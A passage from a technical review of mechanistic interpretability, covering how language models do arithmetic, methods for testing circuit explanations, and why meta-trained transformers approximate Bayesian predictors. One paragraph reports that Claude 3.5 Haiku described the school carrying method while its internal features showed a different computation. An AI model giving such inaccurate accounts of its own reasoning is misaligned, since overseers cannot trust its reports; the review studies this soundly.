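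To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in a vector for the right one. The model's own vector for the right number raised the correct answer's logit by up to 8.34. A vector computed from the nine-part helix raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions in which the vectors vary most and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the helix's result isn't explained by the formula being flexible enough to fit anything.

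Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for $a$ and $b$ to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for $a+b$, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. They conclude that the model uses the Clock algorithm.

There is good evidence that the models represent the sum as a helix, but this doesn't establish that they use the Clock specifically, because the Pizza also produces $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$, scaled by a factor that depends on $a-b$. Identifying how the models combine the two input helices would distinguish the two algorithms, but Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they couldn't isolate that step. They also found that the helix of the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

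In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues proposed that models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, which they call a bag of heuristics, rather than by running a single algorithm. In their account, individual neurons implement rules that respond to a range of values or to a pattern such as a particular last digit. Each neuron raises the logits of the answers that fit its rule, and the right answer gets the largest total increase.

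### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a way to map such calculations in larger models. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for the MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose units are called features. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the MLP outputs and penalises having many features active at once, which tends to give each feature a narrower and clearer role.

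Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The best version for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original only half the time on a test that excluded easy predictions. To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add a correction for every reconstruction error and fix the attention weights at their values in the original model. The outputs then match the original's exactly, and the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and corrections. For example, a feature with activation 3 contributes 1.5 through a connection of weight 0.5.

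An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers keep only the parts with the most influence on the output and group similar features by hand. The corrections guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. Evidence has to come from changing features in the original model and checking whether the effects agree with the graph.

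*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from 2024. The graph shows the model splitting the problem into parallel paths. One path adds roughly 36 to roughly 60 and gets a sum near 92. Another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5, and the two results together select 95.

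The features that combine two digits act like entries in a lookup table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs an intermediate step of this kind. Suppose that a feature's input $h$ is one term for the first number plus another for the second. Then

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4).$$

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. The feature would then also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. A single step therefore can't produce a feature for "the sum is 5", but a second step can build one from features for particular pairs. The argument assumes that attention only moves and adds information, but attention in Nanda's network also multiplied.

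To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the approximate path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 gave 91. Both answers keep the tens digit and change only the last one, which supports the view that the paths are separate. It is harder to explain why the last digits became 8 and 1. The 8 would fit 9 + 9, but then the 1 should have been a 2, from 6 + 6.

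When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add.

### Do these accounts conflict?

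Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once we separate how a model represents numbers from what its neurons do with them. Suppose a model represents the sum $s$ as a helix, and one neuron computes $\cos(2\pi(s-5)/10)$ and is active only when this exceeds 0.9. The cosine is 1 when $s$ ends in 5 and at most 0.81 otherwise, so the neuron follows the rule "the sum ends in 5". Another neuron with the same threshold on $\cos(2\pi(s-95)/100)$ is active for sums from 88 to 102. It is also active for sums about 100 higher or lower, but the linear part of the helix can rule those out. Within the remaining range, only 95 activates both neurons. Researchers could therefore find heuristics in the neurons and a helix in the vectors of the same model.

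Kantamneni and Tegmark's own data fit this explanation. The inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons were mostly waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and replacing those inputs with fitted waves preserved about 75% of the performance. Ameisen and colleagues likewise consider their result broadly consistent with the bag of heuristics.

The Clock combines every pair of numbers with the same rotation rule, while a lookup table has separate entries for separate pairs. If we damaged the part that handles 6 and 9, a table would fail only on sums with those last digits, but a rotation should fail on many more sums. The graph for Haiku is evidence for a table. However, the transcoder's training penalises features that are active often, so it could conceivably break a smooth rotation into pieces that look like table entries. Ameisen and colleagues say that the lookup features seem to result from the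 transcoder's architecture as well as the model's.

GPT-J and Haiku may also do arithmetic differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that a model whose tokens are single digits must use additional steps to combine them. Training also affects which method a model uses. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, cite one experiment in which language models fine-tuned on arithmetic didn't use partial products (such as 30 × 4 and 6 × 4 for 36 × 4), and another in which a different kind of training produced them. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

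Another open question is whether a model reuses the same components when a problem looks different. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) studies this for problems written in symbols, words and code. Lindsey and colleagues found a case of reuse in Haiku. The feature for last digits of 6 and 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6 and 9 feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as the lookup-table account implies.

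These examples are selected successes, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also take attention weights as given, so they can't show how the model selects which numbers to add.

### Algebra with changing symbols

In all of these models, a number token means the same thing every time, so training can give it a fixed place on a circle or helix. Todd and colleagues used problems in which tokens have no fixed meaning. The problems come from groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two elements, such as the numbers 0 to 6 under addition modulo 7. Every group has one element, the identity, that leaves any element it is combined with unchanged. Combining an element with two different partners gives two different results.

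For each sequence, the researchers assign the elements of one or more groups to 16 symbols at random. The sequence lists up to 200 facts, such as "km = t", and the network has to complete new ones. A symbol that stands for the identity in one sequence may stand for something else in the next, so the network has to infer each symbol's meaning from its input. A four-layer transformer learned to do this almost perfectly when given enough facts.

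Todd and colleagues listed five methods that could produce correct answers. For each method, they calculated how many sequences it could solve that the methods earlier in the list couldn't, averaged over sequence lengths. They also tested the network on problems designed for each method.

| Method | Share of ordinary sequences | Share when copying is impossible | Network's accuracy on designed problems |
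|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the same fact | 67.9% | – | 100% |
| Copy the fact with the symbols swapped | 12.1% | – | 98% |
| Recognise the identity | 4.2% | 28.7% | 99% |
| Eliminate impossible answers | 2.7% | 39.1% | 97% |
| Chain several facts together | 3.6% | 16.9% | 60% |

Together the methods could solve about 90% of ordinary sequences, and the network solved 92%. When copying was impossible, the methods could solve 85% and the network solved 87%. The gap understates how much is unexplained, because the methods' totals include every problem that chaining could solve, and the network often failed on those.

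Interventions then isolated three mechanisms beyond copying the same fact:

- **Copying with swapped symbols.** One attention head in the last layer does both kinds of copying. Patching in its output from a sequence with the same fact raised the probability of the right answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head exceeded 0.08. For swapped facts the effect was 0.48. The head isn't checking the algebra: if someone inserts a false fact, it promotes the false answer. It can also go wrong in groups where order matters.
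- **Recognising the identity.** One head promotes both symbols in the question, and the copying head suppresses the one that earlier facts show to be the identity. This leaves the other symbol, which is the right answer. Inserting a fact that falsely marks a symbol as the identity made the head suppress that symbol.
- **Eliminating answers.** Suppose a group contains k, m and t, and the question is "mt = ?". If the facts include "mk = m" and "mm = t", the answer can't be m or t, so it must be k. The network represents the group's members and the excluded answers separately. When Todd and colleagues combined the members from one sequence with the exclusions from another, the network gave the answer that the combination implied 99.8% of the time.

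The last result is a little weaker than it looks, because the researchers had optimized which 16 dimensions to swap so that the swap would produce those answers. The network's results on unfamiliar structures provide independent evidence. It did almost perfectly on groups of eight elements that were absent from training. Its accuracy collapsed on magmas, which have a rule for combining elements but need not obey any of the laws of groups. On quasigroups, where elimination still works but there may be no identity element, accuracy fell overall, but least on the elimination problems.

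## Testing whether an explanation is correct

Nanda and colleagues tested their explanation of modular addition by removing parts of the network, and Lindsey and colleagues tested their own explanations by changing groups of features. Some tests are stricter than others, and a wrong explanation can pass one and fail another. From roughly the weakest test to the strongest, researchers can run the proposed circuit alone, remove it, swap an intermediate value, randomise everything that shouldn't matter if the explanation is correct, or use the explanation to prove how accurate the network is.

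### Running a circuit alone or removing it

Running a circuit alone requires only a list of components and connections. Researchers ablate everything else and measure faithfulness, which is how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})},$$

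where $m$ is the right answer's lead over a particular wrong answer, in logits, and $m(\text{nothing})$ is the lead that remains after ablating every component. If the lead is 4 in the full model, 3 in the circuit and 0 with everything ablated, faithfulness is 0.75. The full model always scores 1, so a high score means little unless the circuit is small. Mueller and colleagues therefore measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and use the average distance from 1 as a score for the method that found the circuits.

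The most studied circuit in a language model is one in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". Its discoverers reported a faithfulness of 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders repeated the test in other reasonable ways and got scores above 100% and below 0%. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score, and ablating at every position in the sentence lowered it.

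The faithfulness score also depends on whether we average the leads before computing it or compute it for each prompt and then average. Suppose the lead on two prompts is 4 and 1 in the full model, and 3 and 2 in the circuit. The total lead is 5 in both, so faithfulness is 100%. But the scores for the separate prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be good even if the circuit behaves quite differently from the model on many prompts.

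The choice of ablation also affects which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues studied a network that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an x. One connection carries only positional information, which is the same for every input. The connection seems unnecessary if its signal is replaced with the value from another input, which changes nothing, but essential if the signal is replaced with zeros, which destroys the information. An earlier evaluation tested three circuit-finding algorithms that used values from other inputs, but it compared their results with the circuit that is correct under zero ablation, and so marked all three as partly wrong. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the algorithms and the reference circuit, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

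Removing the circuit tests whether the model depends on it. Kadem and Zheng describe two criteria from earlier work: removing the parts identified as important in an explanation should damage performance, and removing the others shouldn't. But a backup component can hide the damage, as it can when a single head is removed. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* adds a test for unnecessary parts. In two of the six published circuits it examines, removing 20% of the connections had little effect.

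A circuit that passes all of these tests contains the components that matter, but the tests don't show which algorithm those components carry out.

### Swapping an intermediate value

To test whether a network computes a particular algorithm, researchers have to say which intermediate values the algorithm uses and where the network stores them. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives a precise criterion. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each variable in the algorithm corresponds to a set of neurons, and changing the variable has the same effect on the algorithm's output as the corresponding change to those neurons has on the network's output.

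Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it computes $(a+b)+c$ and stores $a+b$ at a location $L$. On the input (1, 2, 3) it outputs 6. We run it on (5, 9, 4) and save the activation at $L$. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the activation at $L$ with the saved one. The hypothesis predicts $5 + 9 + 3 = 17$. Other outputs would point to other explanations:

| Output | Numbers that affect the output through $L$ |
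|---|---|
| 17 | $a$ and $b$ |
| 14 | $b$ and $c$ |
| 11 | $a$ and $c$ |
| 10 | $a$ only |
| 13 | $b$ only |
| 7 | $c$ only |
| 18 | all three |
| 6 | none |

Any output except 17 refutes the hypothesis for this location. An output of 14 would suggest that the network computes $a+(b+c)$. The network might still store $a+b$ somewhere else. Researchers who test the wrong locations can miss a structure that is present (Stanford AI Lab, *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*).

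The choice of inputs matters too. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), for which the prediction is 12. But a network that stored $b+c$ or $a+c$ at $L$ would also output 12. Their criterion rules out these alternatives by requiring the predicted output for every pair of inputs. In practice, researchers usually test a sample of pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted output.

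Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the addition has already happened at $L$. If $L$ held $a$ and $b$ separately and a later layer added them, every swap would give the same result as if $L$ held the sum. To distinguish these cases, we could check whether inputs with the same $a+b$, such as (1, 2, 3) and (3, 0, 3), produce the same activation at $L$.

A network may spread one variable over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) addresses this with distributed alignment search, which rotates the activation vector and swaps only a few of the new coordinates. The method trains the rotation to make the swaps succeed, so researchers have to measure its accuracy on inputs not used in training.

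### Randomising everything else

Causal scrubbing, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, keeps the value that should matter and changes everything else, whereas an interchange test changes that value. *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation as a list of the activations that researchers can replace without affecting the model's behaviour.

In the addition example, we could replace the activation at $L$ with the one from (3, 0, 7), where $a+b$ is also 3. The output for (1, 2, 3) should stay at 6. If it changes to 10, then $L$ also carries $c$. Causal scrubbing makes replacements like this throughout the network, using activations from random inputs for any part the explanation leaves out. The usual score is the percentage of loss recovered, which is 100% if the scrubbed model predicts as well as the original and 0% if it does no better than a chosen baseline.

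Causal scrubbing requires much more than a list of components. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, describe it as a test of hypotheses about the information at every part of a model and how the model combines it. A vague explanation can pass, because an explanation on which everything matters leaves nothing to replace and so passes automatically. The full version can also take too much computation, because it treats every path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

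### Proving or estimating the accuracy

The most demanding test derives the network's accuracy from the explanation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs. Each network's single attention head attends mainly to the largest number and copies it. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 63 and 62 and the others are much smaller, 63 gets about 77% of the attention.

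We could prove the accuracy without any explanation by running the network on all $64^4$ inputs (about 17 million). Gross and colleagues used the explanation to check fewer cases, assuming the worst about whatever the explanation doesn't cover. For example, they proved that the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers. This reduces the number of cases to on the order of $64^3$ (about 260,000). Shorter proofs also use the fact that attention increases with the size of the number.

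| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check simpler sequences | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

Most of the gap between the guarantee of 70.2% and 100% comes from worst-case assumptions about details that the explanation omits, not from the network's errors. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was higher for networks that fitted the simplified description better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that this makes compact proofs a way to assess any causal explanation, however researchers found it.

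Useful bounds are hard to prove because worst-case errors add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, they overestimated the error by orders of magnitude, which made the guarantee useless. Failing to prove a useful bound is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, especially in a deep network.

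The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, asks for an accurate estimate instead of a guarantee. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of small transformers and recurrent networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The challenge is to estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, at least as precisely as testing random inputs would with the same amount of computation.

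ARC calculated the error rate of a ten-parameter network that finds the position of the second-largest of two numbers. It divided the possible inputs into six regions, each with a simple formula for the output, and got an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random testing would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to estimate it as accurately. The method doesn't extend to much deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

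A network with 432 parameters does the same task for ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number when one position is left out. Using these findings, ARC built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. However, ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade network, or use its findings to make a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. The largest network ARC thought it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers similar small networks as monthly challenges.

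By this standard, no explanation of a language model is close to complete. But a partial explanation can still be right about the part it covers, so the standard is more useful for measuring how much an explanation leaves out than for rejecting it.

### Networks with known algorithms

Researchers can also test their methods on networks whose algorithms they already know. Tracr compiles a RASP program into transformer weights, so the role of every component is known, but compiled weights may be very different from those that training produces. An alternative, described in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), is to train a network on interchange tests until its internal values behave like those of a chosen algorithm. InterpBench (2024) is a collection of trained networks with known circuits. Following InterpBench, Mueller and colleagues trained a network with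 a known circuit to complete the sentences about two names.

The benchmark covers four tasks: these sentences, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The table compares some circuit-finding methods on the sentences. The score for the known circuit is the probability that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it.

| Method | Average distance from perfect faithfulness, GPT-2 (lower is better) | Score for finding the known circuit (higher is better) |
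|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patch each connection separately | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Estimate the effects from gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Average the gradients over several intermediate activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Patching each connection gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2, but in a different model it was worse than a random ranking at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow, and that ablating connections one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together. The results show that success on one model is poor evidence that a method will find the right circuit in another. They don't directly show that a faithful circuit can be wrong, because faithfulness and recovery of the known circuit were measured on different models.

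The benchmark also includes interchange tests, in which distributed alignment search did best overall. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few learned features, did no better than ordinary neurons. In Llama-3.1 8B, distributed alignment search reached 84% accuracy at the best layer for the position of the right answer to a multiple-choice science question, but only 65% for the carried 1 in addition. For example, replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The lower score could mean that the model adds without an explicit carry, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to do, or that the researchers looked in the wrong part of the model.

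*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a later competition on the same benchmark, combining several circuit-finding methods helped and nonlinear methods substantially improved the results for intermediate variables. The second improvement is hard to interpret because a flexible method can pass an interchange test by computing the algorithm itself, even if the transformer does not.

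### When the mapping does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if there are no limits on how an algorithm's variables map to a network's activations, researchers can perfectly match almost any algorithm to any network that does the same task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. Like a probe that computes a variable instead of reading it from the network, the mapping can then work out the input from the activation, calculate the intermediate value and choose a new activation that gives the predicted output.

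The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a flexible nonlinear mapping to reach 100% interchange accuracy on the sentences about two names, even though the language models they tested had random weights and could not do the task.

One reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as the rotations in distributed alignment search. In the same experiments, the accuracy of linear mappings roughly followed the model's ability to do the task, and approached perfect only in the fully trained model. But linear mappings, like linear probes, can miss information that the model encodes nonlinearly. They also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too.

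Another reply is to test the mapping on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear mapping failed. Mueller and colleagues' private test set also contains new names. Researchers whose claims rely on a learned mapping should both test it on new cases and repeat the analysis on an untrained network, since both checks take little effort.

### Several explanations that pass

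Even strict tests may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to compute XOR, including "$a$ or $b$, but not both" and "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$".

In one network with two hidden layers of three neurons, 85 circuits each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. Two candidate algorithms also passed interchange tests perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions.

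XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added random noise, so the tests have few chances to separate rival explanations. A network that predicts Markov chains has to give good probabilities for an enormous number of sequences, so far fewer explanations should fit it. But nobody has shown that the problem disappears in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one either.

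When several explanations fit the same network, researchers have two main options. They could set stricter criteria, requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and to include causal evidence that the parts it leaves out don't matter. Or they could accept more than one explanation, and ask only that each predict the model's behaviour and help people control it. Physicists do something similar when they use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but make the same predictions.

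Researchers don't need to choose between rival explanations that agree on every case that matters. But if people rely on an explanation for untested inputs, where the rivals may disagree, researchers need to find an input on which the rivals disagree and test the model on it. If they can't find one, they should report that the evidence fits several algorithms.

### Judging a published claim

Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for interpretability claims that others can falsify and reproduce. For a claim that a model implements algorithm X, a reader can ask these questions in order:

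1. **What is the claim?** It should specify the intermediate values, where the model stores them and what depends on them. Otherwise it is only a claim about outputs.
2. **Do the outputs fit X better than its rivals?** A fairly good fit isn't enough, as the Clock and the Pizza showed.
3. **Does the circuit work alone?** Check its size, the results for individual inputs and whether the score survives another kind of ablation.
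4. **Does removing it do the expected damage?** If not, look for a backup.
5. **Do swaps give the exact outputs that X predicts?** The inputs should be ones for which rival algorithms predict something else.
6. **Could a learned mapping have done the work?** It should succeed on new cases and fail on an untrained network.
7. **Does the behaviour survive when everything else is random?**
8. **How much of the model's accuracy can the explanation account for?** A proof or a good estimate from the weights is the strongest evidence, but so far it exists only for very small networks.

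## Why training on many tasks yields near-Bayesian predictors, and when it does not

The further a network's predictions are from those of the Bayes predictor for its training tasks, the greater its expected loss, so training rewards predictions close to the Bayes predictor's. The explanation of why the network predicts better than a classical method starts with this fact. The network's circuit can't explain the advantage, because accuracy depends only on outputs.

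### The loss identity

Let $\xi(x)$ be the probability that the training procedure produces the sequence $x$, counting every task that could have generated it. Let $\pi(x)$ be the probability that some predictor gives to the same sequence, which is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens. Adding and subtracting $\log \xi(x)$, as Genewein and colleagues do, splits the predictor's expected loss in two:

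$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_\xi[-\log \pi(x)]}_{\text{predictor's loss}} = \underbrace{\mathbb E_\xi[-\log \xi(x)]}_{\text{Bayes predictor's loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E_\xi\!\left[\log \frac{\xi(x)}{\pi(x)}\right]}_{\text{divergence}}.$$

The Bayes predictor's next-token probabilities multiply to $\xi(x)$, so its loss is the middle term, which training can't change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two predictors agree on every sequence the family can produce. It equals the gap to Bayes, summed over all positions in the sequence.

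In the earlier example of three heads in four tosses, with every bias equally likely beforehand, the Bayes predictor gives heads a probability of 2/3 and has an expected loss of 0.918 bits on the fifth toss. The raw frequency, 3/4, has an expected loss of 0.943 bits. The difference, 0.025 bits, is the divergence between the two predictions. A predictor that knew the coin's bias would lose 0.810 bits on average, so the raw frequency has a regret of about 0.134 bits. Of this, 0.109 bits come from not knowing the bias, which only more tosses can reduce, and 0.025 bits come from using the raw frequency instead of the Bayes prediction.

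There is a similar identity for squared loss. If $m$ is the posterior mean, meaning the average of the possible values weighted by their probability given the data, then any prediction $a$ has an expected loss of

$$\mathbb E[(a-y)^2 \mid \text{data}] = (a-m)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y \mid \text{data}).$$

Suppose the data leave two possible values, 1 and 3, equally likely. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the posterior mean, 2, even though the true value is never 2. A prediction of 2.5 has a squared error of either 2.25 or 0.25, which averages 1.25. Of this, 1 is the variance and 0.25 is the squared distance from the posterior mean. Squared loss therefore trains a network to output the mean of the distribution and nothing else about it.

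### From identity to training method

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) turned this reasoning into a method for training transformers in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. They chose a prior from which a computer could draw artificial datasets, hid some of the labels in each dataset, and trained a transformer to predict the hidden labels. They called the trained transformer a prior-data fitted network. For Gaussian processes, which are random functions whose Bayes predictor has an exact formula, the network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones.

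*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) used the idea to explain why language models learn from examples in a prompt. A document usually keeps the same subject and style, so a model can predict it better by inferring these unstated properties, which the paper calls a latent concept. When a prompt contains several examples of a task, the model can infer their shared concept. On a small artificial dataset with this structure, both transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network without attention) learned in context. The ability can therefore come from the training data and doesn't require attention.

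The identity holds for every predictor, but a trained network comes close to the Bayes predictor only under further conditions. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) lists two: some setting of the weights must compute the Bayes predictor, and training must find that setting. The training tasks must also represent the intended family, and a few recurring tasks may not.

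Finally, the test tasks must resemble the training tasks. The divergence is an average, so errors on sequences that the family rarely produces add almost nothing to it. With the two coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8, the chance of getting exactly 50 heads in 100 tosses is only about one in 60 billion. A fair coin often gives 50 heads or close to it, and training would have taught the network nothing about what to predict on such sequences. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) describes the same risk with real data, where a prior that differs from the true source can systematically distort the results.

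Adding data to the input doesn't always correct a wrong prior. Genewein and colleagues show that a prompt can adapt a network trained on coins of every bias to a single coin of bias 0.2, because enough suitable tosses concentrate the posterior at 0.2. But no sequence of tosses can make the network the best predictor for a coin whose bias may be either 0.2 or 0.8, because the posterior would have to stay split between those two values.

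### Where an advantage comes from

The identity applies to classical methods too. Subtracting the network's loss from the classical method's loss cancels the Bayes predictor's loss:

$$\text{network's advantage} = \text{classical gap to Bayes} - \text{network's gap to Bayes}.$$

So on average over the training family, the network predicts better than a classical method if it is closer to the Bayes predictor. A classical method can be far from the Bayes predictor because it assumes less than the family would justify, as least squares does when it treats all weight vectors alike. It can also assume something different, as ridge regression does if its penalty is wrong for the noise. The network has learned a prior from its training tasks, which is why Bai and colleagues' network, trained on two noise levels, could beat ridge regression with any single penalty. On another task family, the advantage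 may disappear or reverse.

A statistician who knew the family could use the Bayes predictor directly, but it is often impractical to compute. The usual substitute is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws many samples from the posterior and must be rerun for each dataset. With a network, most of the computation happens once, during training, and each new dataset then takes a single pass. This is called amortised inference, and Ortega and colleagues had already described this kind of training as amortising Bayesian inference.

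For Gaussian processes with unknown settings, Müller and colleagues' network was more than 200 times faster than choosing the settings by optimisation, and 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than a leading MCMC method. It was also more accurate than both. All three methods used the same prior, so the network's higher accuracy must have come from a better approximation, not from better assumptions about the data. *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second* (2026) applies amortised inference to models that estimate what animals eat from chemical traces.

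Architecture can also contribute. Müller and colleagues left out positional information, so the order of the examples can't affect the prediction and the network doesn't have to learn to ignore it. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) explains these networks without Bayesian ideas, as predictors with settings tuned in advance. Their random error vanishes on large datasets if no single example has much influence, and the transformer architecture ensures this. For their systematic error to vanish, they must also concentrate on examples near the query, which the architecture doesn't ensure. This analysis helps explain why accuracy keeps improving on datasets larger than those in training, where the loss identity guarantees nothing.

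### How near, and for which tasks

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, proved a bound on the gap to Bayes for regression. Their simplified transformer computes $m$ features of each example, averages them with equal weights, and passes the average to an MLP. After training on $N$ sequences of $p$ examples, each with its own task, its expected gap is at most of order

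$$m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{pN} + \frac{1}{N},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of values in an example, and $\alpha$ measures how smoothly the Bayes predictor responds to changes in the data. Extra features allow a better approximation but need more training data. Longer sequences don't reduce the $1/N$ term, because each sequence still contains only one task.

Wakayama and Suzuki also trained an ordinary transformer on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression. A formula of this shape explained 91% of the variation in the transformer's gap to Bayes, while formulas using only $N$ or only $p$ explained 3% and 2%. This supports the bound's general form, although the proof doesn't cover ordinary attention.

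They also showed that once the input contains a few examples, the error on a mixture of task types is close to what it would be if the type were known from the start, because the probability of the wrong types falls exponentially. With the two coins, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 coin by four and each tail divides them by four. After eight heads in ten tosses, the odds are 4,096 to 1.

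Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, studied mixtures of easy and hard tasks, where smoother functions are easier to estimate. For a function of smoothness $\beta$ with $d$ inputs, the best achievable error after $n$ examples shrinks like $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. With one input, that is $n^{-2/3}$ for $\beta = 1$ and $n^{-8/9}$ for $\beta = 4$. Ma and colleagues proved that a large enough transformer, trained on enough tasks of mixed smoothness, achieves the best rate for each level without being given $\beta$. They argue that this explains why transformers can beat classical algorithms in problems where the Bayes predictor has no simple formula.

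Their result also allows the test tasks to differ from the training tasks. If $\varepsilon$ is the network's gap to Bayes in training and no true value exceeds $R$ in size, its error on the test tasks is at most

$$4R\sqrt{(\chi^2+1)\,\varepsilon} + 2 \times (\text{the Bayes predictor's own error}),$$

where $\chi^2$ measures the difference between the two distributions of tasks. If one kind of task makes up 10% of training and all of the test, $\chi^2 + 1$ is 10, and the part of the bound that depends on the network grows by a factor of about 3.2. If that kind never occurs in training, $\chi^2$ is infinite and the guarantee is lost. The theorem also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest loss, and doesn't specify how large the network must be.

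### When training tasks are few

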